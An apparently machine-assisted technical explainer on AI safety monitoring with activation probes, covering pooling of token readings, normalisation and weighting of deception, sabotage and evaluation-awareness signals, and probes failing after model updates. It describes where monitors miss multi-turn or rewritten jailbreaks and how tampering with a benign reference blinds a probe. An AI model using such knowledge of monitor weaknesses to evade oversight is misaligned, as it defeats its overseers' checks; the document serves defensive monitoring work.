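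The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about five times as many as the moving-average probe, and 42.46% of the rewritten attacks. A variant that used MultiMax instead of the rolling windows had a slightly lower test error (2.50%), but its results varied much more from seed to seed.

Training on long texts can work as well as better pooling. An ordinary attention probe trained on data that included long texts missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources. On a set of public classification tasks, where the test texts resembled the training texts, plain attention pooling did slightly better than the rolling version. The rolling windows seem to help mainly when a probe is used on texts much longer than its training texts.

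### Probes that run while the model writes

Some monitors check an answer as the model produces it, so that they can stop the model partway. Since a single high reading triggers the alarm, this amounts to pooling by the maximum and is just as vulnerable to stray spikes.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) smoothed the logits across tokens. During training, they replaced each token's logit with the mean logit of the latest 16 tokens, so one odd token could not count as strong evidence by itself. In use, they took an exponential moving average instead, which needs less memory because the software stores only one number.

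Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe on labels that cover whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, because the same words appear once with each label. They instead weighted the error at each position by e^z̄, where z̄ is the smoothed logit, so a position with a smoothed logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one at −3. Calling the opening harmless then adds almost nothing to the weighted error, while a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

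The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most, to about 1.4%. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate language-model classifiers did.

One reason may be that such probes over-react to isolated technical terms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a novelist who wants a name for a fictional disease and wonders if "Neo-Ebola" is too close to the real disease. The 16-token smoothing probe classed this as harmful. He, Sel and colleagues instead trained the probe to score each exchange by the average of its eight highest windows, and penalized uneven readings in harmless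 exchanges.

On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the new average raised AUROC, measured only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, from 65% to 79%, and the penalty raised it to 82%. Averaging eight windows worked better than averaging four or sixteen. However, the formula lets windows overlap, so one spike raises sixteen of them at once, which weakens the requirement that several windows agree. The improvement may therefore come more from how the probe learns than from requiring separate pieces of evidence.

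They also tried four values of α for the moving average applied during use. 0.1 worked best and 0.7 worst, which fits the suspicion that 0.5 was too high for the Gemini probe.

Pooling doesn't fully solve the problem of technical terms. Every probe, as well as a fine-tuned language model, did worse than on the main tests when given 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, that contained alarming biological words. The new probe also raised false alarms over long professional conversations full of technical terms, and over a user asking for tips on a video game about spreading a virus. Smoothing can't prevent these errors, because the misleading evidence is sustained across many tokens.

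### Brief, sustained and gradual evidence

To detect a brief passage in a long text, the best default is the maximum of rolling means, with a window about as long as the passage the developer expects. The bare maximum suits cases where a single token can be enough to decide the result, or where a false alarm only triggers a second check that uses few resources. It can also work well when used during training. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used the maximum to detect invented facts in long answers, and it beat the mean in all six comparisons. On one model, its lead grew from 8.1 AUROC points for answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

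When the evidence is spread across the whole text, it makes more sense to average the readings from all tokens, using a plain, softmax-weighted or attention-weighted mean. McKenzie and colleagues found that these three methods worked best for recognising high-stakes conversations, probably because the stakes depend on the context of the whole conversation. Using only the last token's reading worked poorly in their tests.

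*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found, in contrast, that reading only the last token worked best. On texts of at most 512 tokens, it gave an AUROC of 0.952, against 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean. This is plausible because the model reaches the last token after processing everything before it, so its activation there can summarise the text. Much of the mean's shortfall came from including the user's prompt; a mean over the response alone reached 0.932.

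However, a probe that reads only one position is fragile. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos near the position read by a single-token probe lowered its performance by about 12 percentage points, while probes that pooled the whole text lost at most half a point.

Developers should generally reduce token readings to one value the same way in training and in use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes at the last token but scored texts by the maximum over tokens, which lowered AUROC by up to 0.10. The choice of method may matter less for attention signals. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) measured how widely each head spreads its attention to predict whether an answer is correct, and switching between the mean and the maximum over tokens changed the result by no more than about 0.02.

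Evidence that builds up gradually over a conversation needs a method with a longer memory. *SafeDream* (2026) uses a *cumulative sum*, a technique from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ), starting from G₀ = 0

Here Λₜ is the logit for turn t of the conversation, and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation exceeds that average by 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 in successive turns, so the cumulative sum of the differences reaches 3.5. Another conversation has differences of 0.9, −1.0, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.7, and its cumulative sum never exceeds 0.9. The largest difference is 0.9 in both conversations, so the maximum doesn't distinguish them. The mean does, but a hundred harmless turns beforehand would dilute it, while the cumulative sum would normally stay low until the trend began.

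Any accumulating score can end up measuring conversation length. If κ equals the harmless average, ordinary ups and downs cancel only on average, and the sum tends to rise over a long harmless conversation. A slightly higher κ prevents this but delays detection. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a small exploratory test on 59 escalating and 59 harmless conversations. One accumulating score had an AUROC of 0.59, while conversation length alone had 0.68. Developers should compare any such score with conversation length when they test it.

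The pooling method can also reverse the ranking of P and Q. Suppose the values for the sabotage-related feature are maxima. P's 12 comes from a single token with zeros around it, while Q's value is 2 on twenty tokens in a row. With ten-token rolling means, P falls to 1.2 and Q stays at 2. The developer must recompute the benign reference in the same way. If its mean becomes 1 and its standard deviation 0.5, P is 0.4 standard deviations above the benign average and Q is 2 above it. With the other signals unchanged, the plain average of all four falls from 1.50 to 0.35 for P and rises from 1.25 to 1.75 for Q. The developer should read the text around P's one high token before accepting either ranking.

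## Putting different signals on a common scale

P's raw readings add up to 13.2, and the sabotage-related feature accounts for 12 of that only because its activations are larger numbers than logits or shares. If the developer recorded attention as a percentage instead of a share, the attention signal would account for 20 out of 33. Normalisation removes this dependence on units, but each method adds its own assumption, and the ranking of P and Q depends on that assumption.

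### Five methods

In the formulas below, x is the reading, and the mean, SD, minimum and maximum come from the benign reference.

| Method | Formula | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | (x − mean) / SD | One SD is equally worrying on every signal | Extreme benign readings inflate the SD |
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | The full benign range is equally wide, in terms of concern, on every signal | One conversation can set the scale |
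| Percentile | Share of benign readings below x | Only the order of readings matters | Everything above the benign maximum scores 100% |
| Distance to fixed points | (x − a) / (b − a), where a is normal and b is a level that calls for action | Someone can name equally worrying levels for all signals | The levels may be arbitrary |
| Rarity | −log₁₀ p, where p is the share of benign readings at or above x | What is rare in harmless use is worrying | Harmless things can be rare too |

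With equal weights, z-scores and min-max disagree about the two checkpoints.

| Signal | P, z-score | Q, z-score | P, min-max | Q, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sabotage-related feature | 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Loss of attention | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Evaluation-awareness probe | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.385 | 0.435 |

P looks worse on z-scores, but Q looks worse on min-max because the sabotage-related feature has a long tail. Its benign readings span 50 units, or 25 standard deviations, while those of every other signal span only 10 standard deviations. One standard deviation therefore equals 0.04 on the min-max scale for this feature and 0.10 for the others. P's lead of five standard deviations on this feature shrinks to 0.20, while Q's smaller leads on the other three signals add up to 0.40.

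A single harmless conversation may have caused all of this. If the highest benign reading on the feature had been 20 instead of 50, P would also score higher under min-max scaling, 0.475 to 0.45.

### Outliers and heavy tails

Researchers who combine fingerprint and face scanners also have to put different signals on a common scale. *An Integrated Soft Computing Approach to a Multi-biometric Security Model* (2018) warns that min-max scaling is sensitive to outliers, especially when the minimum and maximum come from the data.

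The conversation at 50 also distorts z-scores, though less severely. If the benign reference holds 1,000 conversations, that one reading accounts for more than half of the feature's variance. Removing it would lower the standard deviation from 2 to 1.3 and raise P's z-score from 5 to 7.7.

A z-score of 5 can also be much rarer for one signal than for another. If readings follow a bell curve, about one in 3.5 million is that high. If their distribution is unknown, as many as one in 26 could be. Autoencoder features are usually inactive with occasional bursts, so their readings are probably far from a bell curve. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the same warning about z-scores for country data with long tails.

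Language models can produce outliers far larger than this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied huge values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens, often the first one. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. An autoencoder trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Any scale based on variance can therefore measure mostly these extremes. Leaving out the first token cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so developers need to check each model.

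One common remedy is to trim extreme values. The OECD manual describes an environmental index that sets every value outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to the nearer limit. This is reasonable for ranking countries, but in a safety score the extreme reading may be the one that matters. If the feature's 97.5th percentile is 6, trimming cuts P's reading from 12 to 6 and its z-score from 5 to 2. P's average then falls to 0.75, well below Q's. Developers can safely trim the benign data used to set the scale, but not the reading they are scoring.

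Another remedy replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. A few outliers barely change either number. But if a feature is zero in most benign conversations, its median and median distance are both zero, so the formula divides by zero.

The closest measured comparison of these methods comes from fingerprint matching. *Transformer based Fingerprint Feature Extraction* (2022) reports the share of genuine matches a system rejected when its threshold let through 0.1% of impostors. When the system averaged its scores, normalisation slightly reduced this share, from 2.22% to 1.79% with min-max and 1.77% with z-scores. When it took the highest score instead, normalisation raised the share from 2.51% to 5.82% with min-max and 4.57% with z-scores.

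### Ranks, fixed points and rarity

Ranks are immune to outliers because they ignore the distances between values, but this also means they lose the size of the gaps. In the OECD manual's data on years of schooling, Britain's 9.4 years and Israel's 9.6 are five places apart because several countries sit close together there, while Austria's 8.4 and Hungary's 9.1 are only one place apart. Percentiles in benign traffic have the same problem at the top end, where overseers need the most detail. For example, a reading reached by one in a hundred harmless conversations and a reading reached by only one in a thousand are less than one percentile point apart.

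Fixed reference points are easy to explain, but the simplest method, dividing each reading by a reference value, only works when zero means "none". The OECD manual scores two imaginary countries on temperature and humidity by dividing by the leading country's value. One country's score rises slightly from one year to the next if temperature is in Celsius, but falls slightly if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Logits also have an arbitrary zero. Both probes in the example have a benign mean of 0, so we can't divide by it.

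Using two fixed points avoids this. Suppose an overseer would investigate a deception logit of 4, a feature activation of 22, an attention loss of 0.40 or an awareness logit of 4. If each signal's benign mean is set to 0 and its investigation level to 1, P averages 0.19 and Q averages 0.31. If the overseer would investigate the feature at 10 instead of 22, P's average rises to 0.38 and the ranking reverses. The method depends openly on the overseer's judgement about when to investigate, and someone has to defend that judgement.

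Using rarity, the developer can settle the dispute by counting how many benign conversations reach an activation of 12. Suppose the other three signals roughly follow a bell curve at these levels, and 30% of benign conversations reach Q's activation of 2. Then P has the higher average rarity only if fewer than about 6 in 10,000 benign conversations reach 12. Q's average is 1.15, while P's is 0.93 if 50 in 10,000 reach 12 and 1.27 if only 2 do. The table for P and Q doesn't contain this count, but a developer who has saved the benign readings could get it in minutes.

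### Logits and probabilities

Two probes already share a scale if both output logits or both output probabilities, but averaging the logits can rank the same two cases differently than averaging the probabilities.

| Case | Logits | Mean logit | Probabilities | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −4 | 2 | 0.9997, 0.018 | 0.51 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.73 |

The logistic function compresses extreme values. Raising a logit from 4 to 8 adds 4 to a sum of logits but less than 0.02 to a sum of probabilities. Averaging probabilities therefore limits how much one very confident probe can contribute, while averaging logits allows it to outweigh several less confident ones.

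Averaging probabilities can also make the ranking of cases depend on the proportion of bad examples in the probes' training data, because that proportion shifts every logit. Suppose half of the training examples were bad, but only 1% of real cases are. Correcting both probes for this difference subtracts about 4.6 from every logit. Case A still leads by one on the mean logit, but it now also leads on mean probability, with 0.48 to B's 0.03. The correction reversed the ranking by mean probability even though the evidence about the two cases didn't change.

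Logits aren't fully comparable between probes either. A probe with larger weights gives larger logits, and developers can change the size of the weights with a training setting unrelated to safety. Averaging usually works better if developers first put each probe's logits on a scale based on benign readings. Probabilities make sense when developers have checked them against real frequencies and want an expected rate of bad cases.

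### Which conversations count as normal

The choice of benign reference matters as much as the formula. If the deception probe averages 0 on benign short chats and 1.5 on benign long coding sessions, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then Q's logit of 2 is 2 standard deviations above the mean for short chats but only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean for long coding sessions.

The choice of model for the reference mean and SD also matters. To follow countries over time, the OECD manual uses the mean and SD from one reference year throughout. Paruolo and colleagues likewise note that z-scores from different years are hard to compare if the mean and SD change. For checkpoints, re-estimating the reference each time can erase the change an overseer is looking for. Suppose Q's training raised its deception logit by 2 on every conversation, including harmless ones. Q scores 2 on this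 signal against the original reference but 0 against a reference made from its own benign readings, which lowers its overall average from 1.25 to 0.75.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports a change like this. Wang and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o on narrow datasets of bad advice about subjects such as car maintenance, and the resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after this training. The rise in a single "toxic persona" feature separated the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones. Subtracting each model's own average activation over those prompts would have reduced that rise to zero.

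But part of a rise may come from the subject of the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) corrects for this by using a third model, fine-tuned on harmless data on the same subject, as the reference. If a feature averages 2 in the original model, 5 in the harmless one and 9 in the misaligned one, the subject accounts for a rise of 3 and the bad data for a further 4. This is probably the best reference available, although a developer has to train an extra model to get it.

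### Probes that go stale

Keeping the reference fixed only makes sense if the probe still works on the updated model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Duan trained the probes on two open models, froze the probes, and ran them again after twelve kinds of update to the models. These included quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The results cover 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training run.

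| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share that fell by 0.05 or more | Share that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the private-information probes, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. AUROC understated the practical loss. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at 1% false positives fell by 10 percentage points.

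Duan then tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For types of update that weren't in its training data, the predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. For a model that wasn't in its training data, the predictor was barely better than the table, which isn't surprising given that there were only two models. A developer could use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

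The information usually survived the update, since retraining a probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested an easier repair that needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 stale cases among the 216 tested. Recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, which is a low bar, but the private-information and harmful-request probes returned to roughly their original AUROC.

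A later study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), found a failure that Duan's criteria miss. Shire and Kim kept the probe and its alarm threshold fixed while updating the underlying model. In one update of Mistral-7B, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and Duan's criteria flagged none of the 18. In another test, the false positive rate fell by about 95%, but detection also dropped from 74% to 37%. Most of the increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, which was often tested without its usual chat formatting, so they may overstate the risk from routine updates. Numerical noise doesn't explain the increases, because changing the graphics chip altered the false positive rate by at most 0.3%.

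The change in the false positive rate is largely a problem of scale. Shire and Kim rescaled and shifted the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation. This reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had clearly moved. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the rate back to within 2% of its target. Duan's method of mapping activations back to the old model was much less reliable for this purpose.

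Rescaling the probe's inputs can even make things worse. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the mean and SD of each number in the activation from traffic that was 99% harmless, the false positive rate was 5 to 24 times its target. The probe was trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so the average input lay midway between the two. Centring on harmless traffic probably moved ordinary prompts to that midpoint, much closer to the alarm threshold. When they used an evenly mixed reference set instead, the rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times the target.

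A higher average on harmless text therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become more dangerous. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, brief fine-tuning on safety data raised the false positive rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for the same amount of general training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a similar kind of rise accompanied real misalignment. A developer needs labelled examples or tests of behaviour to tell the two cases apart.

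A different kind of probe may stay more accurate when a model is updated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) uses probes that represent each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts in the same model. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles stay the same. These probes lost less AUROC after updates than standard probes did, and many worked on different models. But some transfers failed outright. A probe for correct mathematical answers scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached about 0.79.

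### A default

For most safety scores, the best default scale is rarity, measured against one fixed baseline model's readings on at least 10,000 benign conversations that resemble real use. Rarity works for signals with differently shaped distributions, prevents any single outlier from setting the scale, and is easy to interpret. A rarity of 3 means that one benign conversation in a thousand reaches that level. After each update, the developer should run the same conversations through the new model and report the score against both the old and new reference readings. If the new checkpoint looks worrying only against the old reference, either the model or the probe has changed, and labelled examples can help to show which. When reasonable scales disagree, as they do for P and Q, the developer should report the disagreement or draw many scales and weights at random to see how often each checkpoint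 scores worse.

Rarity can't distinguish between readings above the benign maximum. Activations of 51 and 500 on the sabotage-related feature would get the same score, so the z-score should accompany it. Rarity also gives high scores to harmless but unusual inputs, such as a conversation in a language that few users speak. It also becomes unreliable if someone tampers with the reference. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to a reference of 1,000 and reset the threshold, the probe caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

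The hardest case is a baseline model that already has the problem being measured. For example, if the baseline deceives users in ordinary conversations that the developer has labelled benign, the reference data will contain many high deception readings, and a new checkpoint that deceives users just as often will look normal.

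## Setting weights and checking what they do

On z-scores with equal weights, P averages 1.50 and Q averages 1.25. Each signal has a weight of 0.25, but only because there are four of them. Suppose the developer instead gives the sabotage-related feature a weight of w and splits the rest equally among the other three signals. P reads 5 on the feature and a total of 1 on the others, while Q reads 0 and 5. Their scores are:

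P = 5w + (1 − w) / 3

Q = 5(1 − w) / 3

P scores higher than Q only if w is above the *break-even weight* of 4/19, or about 0.21. An overseer who gives the feature 20 points out of 100 instead of 25 would conclude that Q is the more worrying checkpoint. If evaluation awareness stays out of the score, the break-even weight falls to 1/6 and equal weighting gives the feature 1/3, so it would take a much larger change in w to put Q ahead.

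### Where weights come from

Most composite indicators use equal weights, which are easy to explain and hard to tune in anyone's favour. But as the OECD manual points out, equal weights are still a choice, and they can hide that nobody knows the right weights. They also make the score depend on how many signals the developer has for each concept. If the developer adds a second deception probe with the same readings as the first, P and Q now tie at 1.40. A third such probe puts Q ahead, 1.50 to 1.33, although neither checkpoint has changed. The simplest remedy is to average the signals for each concept before weighting the concepts.

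Developers can also ask experts to set the weights. In *budget allocation*, each expert divides 100 points among the signals, and the developer averages the answers. The manual recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators. In the *analytic hierarchy process*, experts compare signals two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The developer can then check the ratings for contradictions. For example, an expert who rates deception twice as important as sabotage, and sabotage twice as important as loss of attention, should rate deception four times as important as loss of attention. However, the full set of comparisons grows from 6 for four signals to 1,225 for fifty probes.

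The two expert methods can disagree with each other as well as with equal weights. The manual tests this on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, schooling and technology exports. These are some of the rankings among 23 countries:

| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Budget allocation | Analytic hierarchy process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
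| United States | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Korea | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Korea rises from fifth to second under the analytic hierarchy process because the experts put 46% of the weight on technology exports and the university indicator, compared with 25% under equal weights. Finland comes first under every weighting method.

Averaging the experts' answers can also hide a disagreement. Suppose three experts give the sabotage-related feature 15, 20 and 35 points, and each splits the rest equally. The average is 23.3 points, which makes P look worse, but two of the three experts chose weights that make Q look worse. The developer should therefore publish the individual allocations. The manual also advises against using specialists in a single indicator, so a biodiversity index should rely on biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists. By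 the same reasoning, the person who trained the deception probe shouldn't set its weight.

*Principal components analysis* (PCA) sets weights from the data alone. It finds the weighted sum of signals that varies the most, which favours signals that move together. For example, if the second and third of three standardised signals correlate at 0.7 and the first is uncorrelated with both, the first principal component weights the second and third equally and gives no weight to the first. The fuller method in the manual, a form of factor analysis, combines several components. With two components, it gives the first signal a weight of 0.37.

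PCA is useful for finding overlap between signals, but it seems a poor way to weight a safety score. It could give little or no weight to the one signal that picks up sabotage, because that signal may be unrelated to all the others. Paruolo and colleagues add that PCA weights are hard to interpret and communicate, and mention an index of product market regulation that switched from PCA to a simpler method.

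The *benefit of the doubt* method is even less suitable. It gives each country the weights that make it look best. Without limits on the weights, the method could put all of P's weight on the attention signal and all of Q's on the sabotage-related feature, and both would score zero.

A developer who has labelled examples, which are likely only for a narrow question, can fit the weights to them. This is probably the best choice if the examples resemble real use. Kawasaki and Lee's learned weights for attention heads, for instance, beat a plain average on one dataset but not on another.

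### Weighting by accuracy

A developer can also give more weight to whichever parts of the model predict best on validation data. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, did this for SIREN, a detector of harmful text. They trained a linear probe at each layer and kept the numbers in the activation that the probe relied on most. They then multiplied those numbers by a weight for the layer:

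α = (f − lowest f) / (highest f − lowest f)

Here f is the layer's F1 score on validation data, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. A small neural network computes the final decision using the weighted numbers from all layers.

This formula has the same weakness as min-max normalisation. Suppose three layers have F1 scores of 76, 78 and 79. Their weights are 0, 0.67 and 1, so the first layer contributes nothing despite scoring only three points below the best. Adding a useless fourth layer with a score of 40 would raise the first layer's weight from 0 to 0.92.

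The measured benefit over equal weights was small. The average F1 score over seven benchmarks rose from 84.3 to 85.6 on Qwen3-0.6B and from 84.4 to 85.7 on Llama-3.2-1B, and nearly half of each gain came from a single benchmark. The effect may be small because the neural network can rescale its inputs and undo most of the weighting.

Accuracy is a reasonable basis for weighting layers that all predict the same thing, but much less so for weighting different concepts against each other. A probe for private information may be very accurate simply because private information is easy to recognise, but that doesn't make privacy more important than deception. The manual raises a similar concern about giving more weight to reliable data, since this favours whatever is easy to measure.

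### Soft voting, weighted voting and stacking

Some developers train a complete classifier at each layer and combine the outputs. For example, the classifiers at three layers might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Method | How it works | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voting | Averages the probabilities | (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.60 |
| Weighted voting | Learns one weight per layer, never negative, from validation data | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.75 |
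| Stacking | Trains a second classifier on the layers' probabilities | Logit of −3 + 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.77 |

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, compared these three methods, along with a single classifier trained on all the layers' activations at once. They wanted to detect image models fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any images. Soft voting worked best on two of the three model families and stacking on the third, but the differences were marginal. The best combination did better than the best single layer on all three families, so combining layers mattered more than the method used to combine them.

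Stacking can give a layer a negative weight, as in the example above, where a higher reading at the third layer lowers the score. This may improve accuracy but is hard to explain to an overseer. Stacking can also learn patterns that don't hold on new data. Jiao and colleagues stacked SIREN detectors built on different language models. The best combination of three had an average F1 score of 87.7, against 86.7 for the best single detector. But stacking the detectors for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B gave 85.2, lower than either achieved alone (86.7 and 86.3). The second classifier could have matched the better detector by ignoring the other one, so it had probably overfitted the validation data.

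A good default is the rule in *Telling FIBS*, which weights layers equally but drops any layer whose probe barely learned its task. The cutoff is an average training loss of 0.6, compared with 0.69 for constant guessing. All six layers in the final probes were well below the cutoff, with a highest loss of 0.51. The developer sets this rule before looking at any test data.

### Nominal and effective weights

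Even a carefully chosen nominal weight may not give a signal the influence that the developer intended. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. All three measures are standardised, so each has a variance of 1. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications are unrelated to both. Dividing a sum by three doesn't change its correlations, so the calculation can use the plain sum of the three measures:

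1. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4.
2. The covariance with the sum is 1 for publications and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 for each of the other two.
3. The squared correlation with the sum is the squared covariance divided by the two variances. This gives 1² / 4.4 = 0.227 for publications and 1.7² / 4.4 = 0.657 for teaching and for administration.

Teaching therefore has almost three times as much influence on the score as publications, despite their equal nominal weights. Similarly, if the first signal is the sabotage-related feature and the other two are deception probes trained on similar data, the score mostly follows deception, even though the formula gives sabotage a third of the weight.

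Differences in spread can matter even more. If the three measures are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7, the squared correlations are 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Z-scores remove this problem on the reference data, but min-max scaling doesn't.

Negative correlations have the opposite effect. If the two deception probes correlated at −0.7, they would mostly cancel out, and each one's squared correlation with the score would fall to 0.056, compared with 0.625 for the sabotage-related feature. This could happen in practice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes for different types of deception on Gemma-2-9B and reports that some pairs correlate positively, others negatively, and the rest hardly at all.

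Published rankings have the same problem. The 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* gave the teacher-student ratio a weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions 10%. But Paruolo and colleagues estimated that holding recruiters' opinions constant would remove about 54% of the variance in the score, compared with 20% for the teacher-student ratio.

A developer can calculate the weights from the intended influence of each measure. In the dean's case, weights of 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 would give the three measures equal influence. Some targets, however, are impossible without a negative weight. Suppose two probes correlate at 0.9 and the developer wants the second to have a quarter of the first one's influence. If the second probe's weight is zero, the score is just the first probe, but the second probe's squared correlation with the score is still 0.81, well above a quarter.

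This example also shows a weakness in the measure, which makes a signal look influential even though the formula doesn't use it. An older definition of effective weight avoids this by taking the covariance between a signal's weighted contribution and the score, and dividing it by the score's variance. In the dean's case, the effective weights are 23%, 39% and 39%, and a signal with a nominal weight of zero gets 0%. Paruolo and colleagues object that these shares can be negative and assume linear relationships. Reporting both measures makes sense for a weighted average of a few probes.

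Correlated signals aren't always redundant. The manual gives the example of two measures of e-business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. They correlate at 0.88 but arguably measure different things. Two deception probes might likewise agree on ordinary lies but disagree on the kind that matters most. Putting them in the same group is safer than deleting one.

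Effective weights also depend on the conversations used to calculate them. Two probes might be almost uncorrelated on harmless conversations but strongly correlated on harmful ones. For P and Q, the developer should calculate correlations across individual conversations, because with only two checkpoints, any two signals that change between them have a correlation of 1 or −1.

### The effective number of signals

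Averaging many probes reduces noise only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose k probes have errors with the same variance, and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The average of all k is then as noisy as the average of this many independent probes:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number for 100 probes with a correlation of 0.5 is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Ten such probes give 1.8, so the other ninety add almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many signals the developer adds.

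In this formula, r has to be the correlation between the probes' errors, not between their raw readings. The raw readings of two good deception probes should correlate anyway, because both probes detect which conversations are deceptive. To exclude that agreement, the developer can calculate the correlation separately within the harmless conversations and within the deceptive ones. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect real differences, such as how serious the lies are.

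The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models used as judges rather than from probes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. A second estimate, which doesn't assume that every pair of judges is equally correlated, gave 2.16.

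Better weights helped little. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On one dataset, the best single judge scored 84.2% and the full panel scored 77.7%.

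Probes on one model all use the same activations and are often trained on similar examples, so their errors may well be more correlated than the errors of separate models. Adding a probe trained on different data, or a different type of signal, will usually reduce noise more than adding another copy of an existing probe.

### Re-weighting the Gemini results

The Gemini probe study shows how much weights can matter in a published result. Kramár and colleagues used a weighted test error, with weights of 50 for ordinary false alarms, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. For linear probes, this error was lower with the mean than with the moving average. The last two columns below are new calculations from the nine error rates behind that result. The bottom row is a hypothetical monitor that never raises an alarm.

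| Monitor | Published test error (%) | Weights applied to each rate (%) | Plain average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 6.18 | 12.3 | 35.0 |
| Linear, moving average | 8.63 | 8.5 | 15.8 |
| Attention | 3.53 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| Attention-trained, MultiMax | 21.93 | 19.7 | 16.6 |
| Rolling-means attention | 2.64 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
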